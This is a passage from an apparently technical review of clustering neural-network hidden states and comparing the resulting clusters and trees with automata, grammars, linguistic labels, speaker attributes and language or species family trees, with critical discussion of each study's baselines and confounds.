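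In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) got compact clusters by adding random noise inside the hidden units. Each unit's output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. A little noise changes the output much more in the steep middle of the curve than at the flat ends, where it has almost no effect, so training pushes the active units towards −1 or 1. A penalty on large connection strengths keeps the unneeded units near 0.

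For the Tomita 3 language, only four of the network's 20 units were active, and its hidden states formed eight tight clusters. The transitions between clusters were deterministic, and minimising the resulting eight-state automaton gave the correct five-state one. Networks of this kind, trained on strings of at most 100 letters, stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million letters, while an ordinary LSTM began to fail after about 300,000. When the researchers pushed hidden states out of their clusters, the states returned within a few steps.

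These clusters are real by almost any standard, since they are visible without a clustering algorithm and the network returns to them. But noise produced them, and without it a typical unit took values across the whole range from −1 to 1. We can therefore infer little from these clusters about networks trained in the usual way.

Even clusters this clear can give a misleading tree. The same researchers trained a network to add numbers in base 4, digit by digit, and found 14 clusters in six active units. Only one unit fed back into the next step, so it presumably stored the carry. Two clusters that differed only in that unit would be as close as any two clusters in this network can be, so a dendrogram would join them early, even though they differ in the one value the network has to keep between steps.

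### Transformers

A transformer has no running state, so *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) proposes using the activations just before the output instead. Every earlier symbol can affect these activations directly through attention, so they play a different role from a recurrent hidden state.

At both node 1 and node 3 of Reber's grammar, the next letter is S or X. A transformer could give both nodes the same final activations and still predict every letter correctly, because it can look back at the whole string at the next step. Merged clusters in its last layer therefore don't prove an error, although they would in a recurrent network.

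*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) gets round the problem by avoiding clustering. It uses the L* algorithm, which builds an automaton by repeatedly choosing strings and checking how the model classifies them. This recovers the model's behaviour but does not show how its hidden states are arranged.

Some studies examine transformers' internal activations. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages and collected the outputs of all their layers. For two languages, the models were perfectly accurate and the automaton states were linearly separable. For the third, the best accuracy was 98.3% and some states overlapped. Recurrent networks showed the same link between accuracy and separation, but this study covers only three languages. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers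 with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that, in GPT-2 models that write out intermediate steps, individual units in a late layer can be sorted by the transition rules they respond to.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that here moves among four states and emits one of six symbols at each step. The symbols only partly reveal the state, and he varied how much they reveal to set three levels of difficulty. He trained five transformers at each level and sorted their activations into four clusters with k-means. He matched the clusters to the true states on one part of the data, and on another part counted how often the activations moved from each cluster to each other one.

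The table compares these counts with the true probabilities of moving between states. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different.

| How much the symbols reveal | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much (easy) | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Some (medium) | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
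| Little (hard) | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy condition, the clusters recovered the transitions well, but clusters from an untrained transformer did almost as well. Training made a clear difference only in the medium condition. In the hard condition, the clusters were no better than shuffled ones.

All 15 models predicted almost as well as the best possible predictor, so poor training doesn't explain the failure in the hard condition. When the symbols reveal little about the current state, even the best predictor can only assign a probability to each of the four states. These probabilities vary continuously, so there is no reason to expect an accurate model's hidden states to form four clusters. Hidden states should therefore be compared with what can be inferred from the symbols the model has read, because those symbols don't always identify the state of the generating process.

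### Grammars with a known tree

An automaton gives the correct groups but no correct hierarchy above them. The random hierarchy model is an artificial grammar with a known tree. It starts from one hidden symbol, replaces it with a short sequence of symbols from the level below, and repeats this for each new symbol until it reaches the visible letters. Every symbol has m alternative expansions, chosen at random when the grammar is created, and no two symbols share an expansion.

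Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, prove that repeated clustering can recover this structure. Suppose the hidden symbol A can become "xy" or "zz". The grammar chooses between them at random, so the choice has no effect on the rest of the string. Over many strings, "xy" and "zz" therefore have the same neighbours equally often. The authors call such sequences synonyms, and their algorithm finds them as follows:

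1. For each short sequence, count how often each symbol appears in a nearby sequence from the same part of the tree.
2. Cluster the sequences by these frequencies with k-means, using as many clusters as there are symbols at each level (v).
3. Replace each sequence with the label of its cluster, which gives a shorter string one level up.
4. Repeat with the new strings.

The algorithm needs a number of strings proportional to v × m³, apart from logarithmic factors, and this number hardly depends on the number of levels. Methods that predict visible letters need about v × m^(L+1) strings for L levels. If the constants are equal, that is 16 times as many for m = 4 and L = 4. In simulations with five levels, the algorithm became accurate at about the predicted number of strings.

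The proof assumes that all permitted sequences are about equally common, that different hidden symbols have clearly different neighbours, and that the clustering method tolerates small errors. The algorithm also needs to know where each sequence begins and ends, which it gets from the fixed shape of the tree. It can't identify the symbol at the top of the tree, because that symbol has no surrounding context.

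The algorithm clusters frequencies counted in the strings, with no neural network involved, so this result is not evidence for dendrograms of hidden states. The hierarchy the algorithm recovers also differs from a dendrogram's. The tree in this grammar shows which parts make up a whole, as a sentence diagram puts "the" and "cat" together in one phrase, whereas a dendrogram groups similar items, such as "cat" and "dog". At each level, the algorithm produces flat groups, and the groups at one level are not unions of the groups below.

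Korchinski and colleagues also tested the hidden states of a network trained with data2vec, a method in which the network predicts activations instead of letters at masked positions. They replaced sequences in the input with either synonyms or unrelated strings and compared how much the hidden states changed. Synonyms changed them less than unrelated strings did at all three levels tested. This difference was near zero with little training data and grew with more, so it came from training. Because the test starts from known synonyms, it doesn't show that clustering the hidden states would find them.

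Transformers trained to predict the next letter can also learn this kind of tree. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), who trained models the size of GPT-2 on deeply nested grammars. Some attention heads gathered information from the parts of a phrase to compute the symbol above them in the tree. That hierarchy is in how the model combines information across positions, so a tree built from distances between individual hidden states could miss it.

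A grammar with categories nested inside larger categories is a closer match for a dendrogram. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer on such a grammar, with global, middle and local categories, saved the model every 1,000 steps, and reduced its word vectors to two dimensions. By step 24,000 the words had separated into the global categories, but no clusters for the middle or local categories were visible. The vectors were input embeddings, which don't depend on context, and the reduction to two dimensions may have hidden finer groups. Clustering each layer's contextual hidden states at full dimension would show whether the other two levels were there.

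## Clusters in text and speech models compared with human categories

Researchers who cluster the hidden states of text and speech models compare the clusters with categories people have defined, such as parts of speech, dictionary meanings, or the sex and nationality of a speaker. They do this because ordinary language has no minimal automaton to check a network against. Much of the recent work on text follows *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022).

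### A thousand clusters from BERT

The researchers drew 250,000 sentences, about 5 million tokens, from 2018 news articles. To save memory, they removed function words such as "the" and "of", and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. About 210,000 tokens remained. They built a separate tree for each layer of BERT with Ward's linkage and cut each one into 1,000 clusters. They chose this number by experiment, to avoid many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words.

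The frequency limit keeps only words that occur at most ten times in 5 million, so all the trees leave out most everyday nouns, verbs and adjectives. Names and figures probably make up much of what is left. The clusters therefore show how BERT arranges the rarer words in news reports, which may differ from how it arranges common ones.

The researchers counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label. They tried ten kinds of label, with these results in the last layer:

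| Kind of label | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tag (such as person or place) | 96 |
| CCG tag (how a word combines with its neighbours) | 87 |
| Type of phrase | 63 |
| WordNet (a database of word meanings) | 39 |
| First word in the sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| LIWC (word lists for psychological categories) | 15 |
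| Suffix | 5 |

One cluster can match several kinds of label, so the counts overlap. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. They concluded that BERT has learned the broad classes but does not strictly follow the finer ones.

As with the merged automaton states, coarser labels make matches easier. How much of the increase is due to chance depends on how common the merged labels are. Suppose a cluster contains one token each of 20 words chosen at random. It has a 21% chance of reaching the 90% threshold for nouns if 80% of all words in the sample are nouns, but a 0.02% chance if half are. A sample full of names could be closer to the 80% case, so the 50% figure needs a baseline from shuffled labels.

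The source of the labels may also have raised the scores. For parts of speech, semantic tags, CCG tags and phrases, the researchers trained a classifier built on BERT and used it to label the news sentences. If BERT represents a rare noun much like a verb, the classifier may label it a verb and the clustering may put it among verbs, which would count as agreement. The WordNet and LIWC labels came from word lists, so they avoid this problem but don't reflect the context of each token.

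### Changes across layers

Dalvi and colleagues plotted the number of matches in each layer as a fraction of the highest count for that kind of label. The curves show where each kind peaks, but not which kind is most common in a given layer. The curve for suffixes can look as tall as the one for parts of speech, even though suffixes matched only five clusters in the last layer.

- Clusters with shared letter sequences were most common in the embedding layer, where BERT has not yet used any context, and became steadily rarer.
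- Suffixes peaked in the lower middle layers.
- Parts of speech, semantic tags, CCG tags and phrases matched few clusters in the lower layers and most in the middle and upper ones.
- Matches with capitalisation increased towards the top.
- WordNet and LIWC matched best in the embedding layer and declined after the middle.
- Clusters of first words appeared only in the last layers, although BERT receives each word's position at the start.

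The researchers attribute the letter clusters to the way BERT splits rare words into pieces, since two words that share a piece share part of their vector. The decline in WordNet matches is consistent with the probing results of Li and Subramani, whose classifiers identified a word's dictionary form less accurately in later layers. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* found a similar pattern in models of program code, where shared prefixes and suffixes mattered most in the lower layers. Higher layers still had clusters based on shared prefixes and suffixes, but mostly ones whose members also shared a syntactic role, such as identifiers with the same ending.

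### The unmatched clusters

A cluster without a matching label may still have a clear theme. Dalvi and colleagues describe three kinds of unmatched cluster. Some combined existing labels. For example, one cluster contained several verb forms, and another contained singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. Others had a theme that none of the labels covered, such as compound words. The researchers could not make sense of the rest.

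To estimate how common such cases are, three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. They used 174 different labels, of which 152 described meaning.

Many of these labels were finer than anything in the standard sets. Decimal numbers were split into percentages and sums of money, which a part-of-speech tagger would all mark as numbers. Land, sea and flying animals were in separate clusters. One cluster put "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Another put the footballer's name "Musa" among Arab names, although the sentence listed it with Russian ones. The authors point out that such groupings could bias decisions, for instance in an application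 that assesses loans.

The 87% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the annotators could accept any linguistic relation, including spelling and capitalisation. Adding random clusters to the task would show how often annotators see a theme when there is none. Random clusters drawn from the same part of speech would be a harder test and would show whether the finer themes are real.

The annotators also checked the nesting by judging whether pairs of clusters that merge next in the tree made sense as one group, as US rock bands and UK rock bands do. They accepted 142 of 187 pairs (76%). Most studies of BERT's clusters attempt less than this, but the check covers only the level just above the cut. It also needs a baseline, because any two clusters of people's names make a sensible group, wherever they are in the tree. If annotators accepted 60% of pairs taken from distant branches,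 only the remaining 16 percentage points could be attributed to the tree.

### Larger samples and other algorithms

Later studies used the same procedure for other purposes. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) applied it to models before and after further training on a task. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used the clusters to explain individual predictions. It also included the vector that BERT-like models use to classify a whole sentence, treating it as another word, so a cluster could contain words, sentences or both. Tokens of "trump" fell into different clusters depending on the sense of the word.

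The memory limit remained, so Hawasly and colleagues tested whether algorithms that need less memory give worse clusters. They used two scores. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same label. Coverage is the share of labels that at least one cluster matches. They ignored clusters with five or fewer different words. The table shows their results for the last layer of BERT, with 600 clusters for each algorithm. Each cell gives alignment, then coverage, in percent.

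| Labels | Ward's tree, 222,000 to 245,000 tokens | K-means, same tokens | Leaders, 797,000 to 923,000 tokens | K-means, same larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 47.8 / 60.0 | 60.2 / 60.0 | 62.0 / 71.1 | 68.3 / 75.5 |
| CCG | 67.2 / 22.6 | 70.5 / 23.6 | 73.5 / 25.5 | 76.8 / 25.9 |
| Semantic | 46.8 / 50.7 | 58.8 / 59.7 | 58.2 / 61.2 | 68.0 / 67.2 |

K-means equalled or beat Ward's tree on every score when both had the same data. All scores rose with more data. Ward's tree may have scored lower partly because it produced a few very large clusters as well as more small ones, and a very large cluster is unlikely to be 95% one part of speech. Another possible reason is that Ward's method cannot undo early merges.

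We can learn little about BERT in its original form from these percentages, because the researchers had first trained each copy of BERT further on the same labels they used for scoring. This training pulls the upper layers towards those labels. The researchers did this to create a space in which good clusters should match the labels. The 60% for parts of speech is therefore not comparable with the 30% that Dalvi and colleagues found in an ordinary BERT, where they also used a different threshold and number of clusters.

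Like purity, neither score penalises splitting a category into many clusters, so a hundred clusters of surnames would count as a hundred aligned clusters. This makes alignment a weak reason to prefer one algorithm. The result still matters when choosing a method, because if k-means finds flat groups at least as well as hierarchical clustering, a tree is only worth building for its upper levels, which these scores don't measure.

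Yu and colleagues take a less favourable view of k-means. They write that it may give less coherent concepts than hierarchical clustering. In their own evaluation, language models ranked the concepts from three methods, with 1 as the best rank. These are the average ranks for two classification tasks:

| Task and model | Codebook | K-means | Ward's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, RoBERTa | 2.20 | 2.01 | 1.77 |
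| News topics, Llama-2-7B | 2.08 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| News topics, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 1.82 | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| Film reviews, Llama-2-7B | 2.03 | 2.26 | 1.66 |
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.92 | 2.14 | 1.99 |

K-means ranked last in three of the six cases and first in one, by a wide margin. On a third task, detecting toxic comments, it ranked behind the codebook for all three models, most clearly for Llama (2.80 against 1.63). This is some evidence that k-means clusters are less coherent, but the pattern is uneven, and some differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For Qwen on news topics, for example, the three averages are within 0.08 of one another, each with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

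The two studies also measured different things. A cluster of past-tense verbs with nothing else in common would score perfectly on parts of speech, but a judge looking for a shared meaning might rank it low. A k-means cluster can therefore score well in Hawasly and colleagues' evaluation and poorly in Yu and colleagues' without the results conflicting. Neither evaluation tests whether small groups combine into sensible larger ones.

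### Groups within groups

In *Concept Formation and Alignment in Language Models*, Khatir and Reddy (2024) looked for nested categories in the older GloVe word vectors and in the transformers ALBERT and T5. They used input embeddings, which give each vocabulary entry one fixed vector regardless of context. Their groups therefore consist of types, and the vectors are not hidden states in the sense used here.

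They did not use agglomerative clustering. They linked every vocabulary entry to its k nearest neighbours by cosine distance and gave closer neighbours stronger links. An algorithm then looked for communities, which are sets of entries with more links among themselves than a random network would have. Within each community, they repeated the procedure with a smaller k. For ALBERT, which has 30,000 vocabulary entries, this gave the following numbers of communities:

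| k | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 12 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 8 | 133 | 1,058 | 4,442 | 7,718 | 8,626 |

The top-level communities included names of people and places, adverbs, word fragments, numbers, and a large remainder. The next level divided names into people and places and split the remainder into themes such as relationships, social structures and moving creatures. The smallest communities averaged three or four entries and mostly contained forms of the same word.

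Khatir and Reddy scored each community by its precision, the share of its members that belong to the category they assigned to it. Communities of male and female first names had precisions of 0.85 and 0.87 against a database of names. A community of US places had a precision of 0.80, while communities of German and French places had only 0.41. Some of the errors were in the database, which listed "Carolina" as a city in Brazil.

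The results for names by country are less informative. The researchers compared each community with every country and usually named it after the country with the best score. They listed only communities with more than ten members and a precision above 0.5, which guarantees good scores in the table. This selection can't explain the highest scores, such as 0.95 for a community of 20 German surnames, but the table doesn't show how many communities had no clear country.

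Precision also scores each community separately. Khatir and Reddy describe the nesting in words but do not score it against a taxonomy. The procedure only divides existing communities, so the method itself produces the nesting, as in a dendrogram.

They acknowledge that ALBERT's vocabulary contains far more English names than names from other languages. At k = 75, English first names already formed separate communities for men and women, while a community for East Asia still mixed names of people with places. In dendrograms too, the level at which a category appears depends partly on how many of its words the vocabulary contains. Treating that level as a measure of generality would imply that "male English name" is as general as "East Asian name or place".

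The study also compared the models with each other. A community in one model counted as mapped if more than half of its words were in a single community of the other model. At k = 6, the mapped share was 97% for T5 and ALBERT, 91% for T5 and GloVe, and 70% for ALBERT and GloVe. The study suggests that T5 and ALBERT agree most because both are transformers.

The number of shared words may also explain the differences in agreement. The comparison used only words in both models' vocabularies: 5,055 for T5 and ALBERT, 14,861 for T5 and GloVe, and 25,869 for ALBERT and GloVe. The fewer words two models shared, the better they seemed to agree. ALBERT had 8,626 communities at k = 6, so it shared less than one word per community with T5. Many communities probably had only one word left, and a single word always counts as "together" in the other model. Repeating the comparison with 5,055 randomly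 chosen shared words for each pair would separate the two explanations.

Even a good match with a taxonomy at several levels can arise because the model has learned which pairs of words occur together, without any mechanism specific to hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to occur together in text. From this, it proves that the directions in which word2vec vectors vary most separate the broad branches of the hierarchy, and that the directions of next-greatest variation separate finer ones. It also found this order in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score each possible next word.

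A tree may also be the wrong structure for human categories. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that language models represent concepts as combinations of attributes, and compares the resulting structure with parts of WordNet. In such a lattice, one concept can come under several others, so "queen" can be under both "woman" and "monarch". A dendrogram can show only one of these two relationships.

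### Phonemes

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała applied the same method to speech in *Encoding of Phonology in a Recurrent Neural Model of Grounded Speech* (2017). They took a recurrent network trained to match images with spoken descriptions and clustered its vectors for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The tree resembled the groupings that linguists use, even though the network was trained without phoneme labels.

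Linguists group phonemes largely by how speakers produce them, and sounds produced in similar ways tend to sound similar. The audio input therefore already contains much of the grouping. Comparing any speech model's tree with one built directly from the audio features would show how much the network adds.

### A tree of voices

Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, built trees from a network that recognises people by their voices. Other researchers had trained the network on short audio clips labelled only by speaker. Xu and colleagues gave it clips of 40 speakers from a separate test collection and took the vectors from the layer before the output.

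The researchers clustered speech clips of 0.2, 1, 2 and 4 seconds using single linkage and eight versions of HDBSCAN with increasingly strict density requirements. They measured how well each of the 36 clusterings matched the speakers' identity, gender and nationality. Single linkage on four-second clips did best, with scores close to 1 for identity and gender and above 0.6 for nationality. The network's error rate in deciding whether two clips came from the same person also fell as the clips got longer, from 22% at 0.2 seconds to 2.2% at four seconds.

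They then labelled the branches of the best tree. The classes were the 40 speakers, two genders, 12 nationalities, and 24 combinations such as "Ireland and male", 78 in all. Their score for a class and a branch is the smaller of two shares:

- precision, the share of the branch's clips that belong to the class
- recall, the share of the class's clips that are in the branch

This is called the Liebig score, after the principle that the scarcest resource limits growth. If precision is 0.81 and recall is 0.73, the score is 0.73, meaning the branch misses 27% of the class. The more common F-score averages the two and gives 0.77, which has no such direct meaning.

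The matching procedure compares every remaining class with every branch, takes the pair with the highest score, removes that class from the list, and repeats until no classes are left. Branches stay available, so two classes can match the same branch. The tree diagram shows only branches with more than 800 clips and matches with scores of at least 0.25.

The top split separated male from female voices. Men produced 98% of the clips in the male branch, and women produced 99% of those in the female branch. Below that, most branches matched a combination of gender and nationality. The male branch divided into "India and male" and "USA and male", and the "USA and male" branch contained smaller branches for men from Mexico, Ireland, the UK and Canada.

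### Nationalities with one speaker

Xu and colleagues suggest that the branches for Irish, British and Canadian men are close together because the three countries have historical and linguistic ties. This is hard to support with so few speakers. If 40 people fill all 24 combinations of gender and nationality, at least eight combinations contain only one person.

The network learned in training to place clips of the same person close together, so a class with only one speaker will match a branch almost perfectly, whatever the speaker's nationality. "Ireland and male" scores 1.00, as it would if the class contained a single Irishman whose voice the network recognised well. If a class has two speakers, the branch for either one has full precision and about half the recall, so the score is about 0.5 even if the two voices are far apart in the tree.

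A fair baseline would shuffle the nationalities by speaker rather than by clip and repeat the whole matching procedure. Many of the small classes would probably still score high. If so, the branches for Ireland and Canada show that the network distinguishes individual speakers, and their positions in the tree show only that a few particular voices are similar.

The label "USA and male" also overstates how uniform the branch is, since only 65% of its clips come from American men. The male branch split into this group and an Indian one, so "men other than the Indian speakers" may describe it about as well. Because the British branch lies inside the American one, the authors infer that the patterns of American men's voices include those of British men's voices. But the British branch would also lie there if the larger branch were a mix of nationalities in which Americans were the largest group.

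The split between men and women doesn't have this weakness, because both groups are large and a random division of 40 speakers would almost never separate them so cleanly. It is still unclear which property of the voices the split follows.

### What a split by pitch would look like

Men's voices have an average pitch of about 120 hertz and women's about 200, with some overlap. Pitch is therefore useful to a network that recognises speakers. The network could also use the resonances of the throat and mouth, which are usually lower in men because the passage is longer.

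Suppose each hidden state contained only the pitch of its clip, and the speakers were four men at 98, 112, 125 and 139 hertz and four women at 178, 193, 207 and 224 hertz. The largest gap between neighbouring pitches is the 39 hertz between the men and the women, so single linkage merges those two groups last. They form the top two branches of the tree, each with a Liebig score of 1.00. Someone who saw only the labelled tree could not tell that it was based on pitch.

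In a tree that groups speakers by pitch, a man with a 170-hertz voice would join the women's branch, because his voice is 8 hertz from the nearest woman's and 31 hertz from the nearest man's. He would probably stay with the men if the tree followed resonance instead. If pitch explains the split in the real tree, the 1% to 2% of clips that are misplaced should mostly come from high-pitched men and low-pitched women.

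In a tree built from pitch alone, every branch covers an unbroken range of pitch, and neighbouring branches never overlap. Measuring the pitch of the clips in the American and Indian male branches, for example, would show whether their ranges overlap. If they do, something other than pitch separates those branches, though pitch could still explain the split at the top of the tree.

Single linkage makes it somewhat harder to explain the split between male and female voices by pitch alone. If we add two clips at 150 and 160 hertz to the nine voices, the largest gap becomes the 17 hertz between the two highest women, so the top split separates one woman from everyone else. With thousands of clips from 40 people, some would probably fall between the typical male and female ranges. The male-female split could survive if there were few such clips, especially since the published drawing leaves out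 small branches. A clean division under single linkage therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that some other property also separates the voices.

Two further tests would be more direct. Software can raise the pitch of a man's recording while leaving the resonances almost unchanged. If the altered clips move to the female branch, the network relies mainly on pitch. A researcher could also build a tree from the measured pitch of each clip and score it in the same way. If that tree separated men from women with the same 98% and 99% precision, the split at the top of the network's tree would not be evidence that the network uses anything beyond pitch. Xu and colleagues report neither test.

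## Trees compared with known family trees of languages and species

Labels such as gender and nationality have at most two levels, so they can test little of a tree's nesting. Languages and species have full family trees, which linguists and biologists built independently of the network. Researchers can compare a model's tree with these at every level, from close relatives to the deepest splits. They usually measure relatedness by the length of the path between two leaves of the family tree, then correlate it with the distance between the same two items in the model.

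A good match between the cluster tree and the known family tree has more than one explanation. Related languages share much of their grammar and are often spoken in neighboring areas, and related species have similar DNA. If a model's hidden states reflect any one of these, clustering them will produce a tree close to the family tree.

### Language vectors from translated speeches

In *What Do Language Representations Really Represent?*, Bjerva, Östling and colleagues (2019) trained a two-layer LSTM on English translations of European Parliament speeches. Each original language had one vector, which the LSTM received at every step along with the English text. Training adjusted these vectors together with the network's weights, so languages that leave similar traces in English translations ended up with similar vectors.

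These vectors are learned inputs, like word embeddings, and not hidden states at a position in a text.

Speakers from different countries talk about different places and issues, which could separate the languages for reasons unrelated to grammar. The researchers therefore trained further versions of the model on text in which grammatical tags replaced some or all of the words. They clustered each set of vectors with Ward's linkage and cosine distance, and compared the trees with a published family tree of 17 Indo-European languages. The score sums the squared differences between path lengths in the two trees, so a lower score means a closer match.

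| Input to the model | Distance from the family tree |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.527 |
| Function words and parts of speech | 0.556 |
| Parts of speech only | 0.517 |
| Phrase structure | 0.361 |
| Grammatical relations between words | 0.321 |
| Random trees | 0.724 (standard deviation 0.07) |

The last two models came much closer to the family tree than the others. But Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner had already reached 0.353 on the same speeches in 2017 by counting sequences of three parts of speech, without a neural network.

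### Descent, geography and grammar

Bjerva and colleagues then asked which kind of similarity the vectors reflect. They compared distances between the vectors with three other distances:

- Descent: the path length between two languages in the family tree.
- Geography: the distance between the places where the languages are spoken, with one point on the map for each language.
- Structure: the cosine distance between counts of grammatical links in parsed texts. A link records the parts of speech of two connected words, their relation and their order, which gives 8,607 kinds of link.

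Distances between the language vectors had a higher rank correlation with structure than with descent. The three outside measures also correlated considerably with one another, which is why a tree based on grammar can look like a family tree. Clustering the structural counts themselves produced a tree that resembled the family tree, except that it separated Romanian from the other Romance languages, grouped English with Danish and Swedish instead of Dutch and German, and grouped Latvian and Lithuanian with Estonian and Finnish.

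The paper supports its conclusion with an algorithm that links two variables only if they remain correlated when other variables are held constant. The algorithm found no link between descent and any set of language vectors. The only outside measure it linked to the vectors was structure, and only for the model trained on raw text. This is odd support for the structural explanation, which would predict links to the two models trained on syntax. The algorithm may have missed some real links, because 17 languages give only 136 pairs and it required p < 0.001.

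The correlation with structure may also be partly built in for the model of grammatical relations, because its input consisted of parts of speech, relation and direction, which the structural measure also counts. One set of texts was in English and the other in the original languages, but the agreement is still less surprising than it would be for a model trained on something else.

These problems weaken the claim that structure is the right explanation. They don't support descent as the explanation, because the paper shows that at least one other explanation fits the same vectors better than descent does.

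### Other models of many languages

Researchers have found family groups in several other models. According to *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations* (2023), Östling and Tiedemann trained a model on Bible translations in 990 languages and could reconstruct family relationships from its language vectors. The paper also criticizes some studies for reporting that such vectors encode grammatical features, such as word order, without checking whether the vectors merely group languages by family or region.

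Contextual vectors from a multilingual model can also be used to group languages into families. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) describes how Rama and colleagues passed words for the same basic concepts in many languages through multilingual BERT. They measured the cosine distance between two languages for each concept and averaged over concepts. The resulting clusters matched expert classifications well. But related languages often spell these words alike, so the input itself makes these groups more likely.

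*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) did something similar with the translation model NLLB-200, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. The dendrogram had cohesive branches for six large families, including Indo-European, Turkic and Austronesian. The study also correlated the model's distances with differences in how the words sound, for the 88 languages with both measures. The correlation was only 0.24, even when the model received each word alone instead of in an English sentence. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001 in a shuffling test), but sound differences account for only about 6% of the variation in the ranks.

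Part of the remaining variation may come from the amount of training data. In NLLB-200, 40 languages with plentiful data were closer on average to all other languages than the 95 with less. A tree could therefore place two languages at its edge because they have little training data, regardless of their history.

*Rediscovering the Slavic Continuum in Representations Emerging from Neural Models* (2020) describes a network that received reconstructed words of Proto-Slavic, the ancestor of the Slavic languages, and produced their modern forms. Clustering the network's language vectors reproduced the Slavic family tree. The task was itself close to reconstructing descent, because the vectors had to encode the sound changes that separate each language from Proto-Slavic, and linguists use such changes as evidence of descent.

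### Bacteria in Evo 2

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) compares Evo 2's hidden states with a much larger family tree. Evo 2 is a model that the Arc Institute trained to predict DNA one base (letter) at a time. The family tree comes from the Genome Taxonomy Database and covers more than 2,400 bacterial species. Its branch lengths reflect mutations in 120 genes that the species share.

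If two species have nearly identical copies of a gene, any model will produce similar hidden states for those copies. To avoid comparing matching copies, Goodfire sampled 4,000-base stretches at random places in each genome, independently for each species, until they covered about 5% of the genome. They took the states from layer 24 of 32 and averaged them over the last 2,000 bases of each stretch, so that the model always had some context. This gave one vector per species.

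One study linked every species to its 27 nearest neighbours by angle and measured the shortest path between species through these links, instead of building a dendrogram. Path length increased with evolutionary distance except for the most distant pairs. Nearly all of those pairs included a species from Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

The researchers also trained a linear map to ten dimensions so that angles between species would match their evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in training and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree left out of training. The second figure is the better guide because the map was fitted to the training species. It shows that ten suitable directions exist, but clustering the full vectors weights all directions by how much they vary. The ten dimensions held about 70% of the variance,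 so an ordinary dendrogram would probably show part of the same pattern.

Random sampling removes the similarity between copies of one gene, but related species also have similar DNA throughout their genomes. For example, they tend to have a similar proportion of the bases G and C, and to use the same three-base codes most often for a given amino acid. When Goodfire's researchers predicted each species' position in the ten dimensions from the frequencies of combinations of up to four bases, the correlation was again about 0.9. They compare these patterns to an author's style, and suggest that Evo 2 may recognise a species by its style and use this to predict the next base. But the averages could also just reflect these frequencies, as the averages in Elman's network reflected the frequencies of preceding words.

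*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an informal attempt to repeat the study in under a week, found the same trends but much weaker ones:

| Measure | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Ten trained dimensions | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The repeat used 2,458 species from three files of Evo 2's training data. Its main explanation for the gap is uneven coverage of the family tree. Its other suggestion is that the last row is an unfair comparison, on the assumption that the original 0.98 is a score on held-out branches. But Goodfire reports 0.98 as the score on training species, so both figures are of the same kind and the gap remains unexplained.

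Another possible confound, noted in the replication study, is that one of the data sets used to train Evo 2 includes tags giving each species' full classification, spaced 131,000 bases apart. If the model received these tags as input during training, it may have learned the classification partly from them rather than from DNA alone.

### Protein families

Biologists build protein family trees from amino acid sequences, the same data that protein models receive. Because the reference tree is itself based on a corrected measure of sequence similarity, it is especially hard to rule out that the model's tree reflects only sequence similarity.

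In *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) studied MSA Transformer, a model that reads many related proteins at once, with matching positions lined up. They found that simple combinations of its attention weights correlated strongly with Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two sequences differ. They concluded that the model encodes detailed family relationships, although they measured only raw sequence similarity.

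Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, compared models' hidden states with family trees for 114 sets of related proteins. They averaged each protein's hidden states into one vector, measured the Euclidean distances between vectors, and correlated these with path lengths in the trees, averaged over ten trees per set. ESM2 generally matched the trees best among the models they compared.

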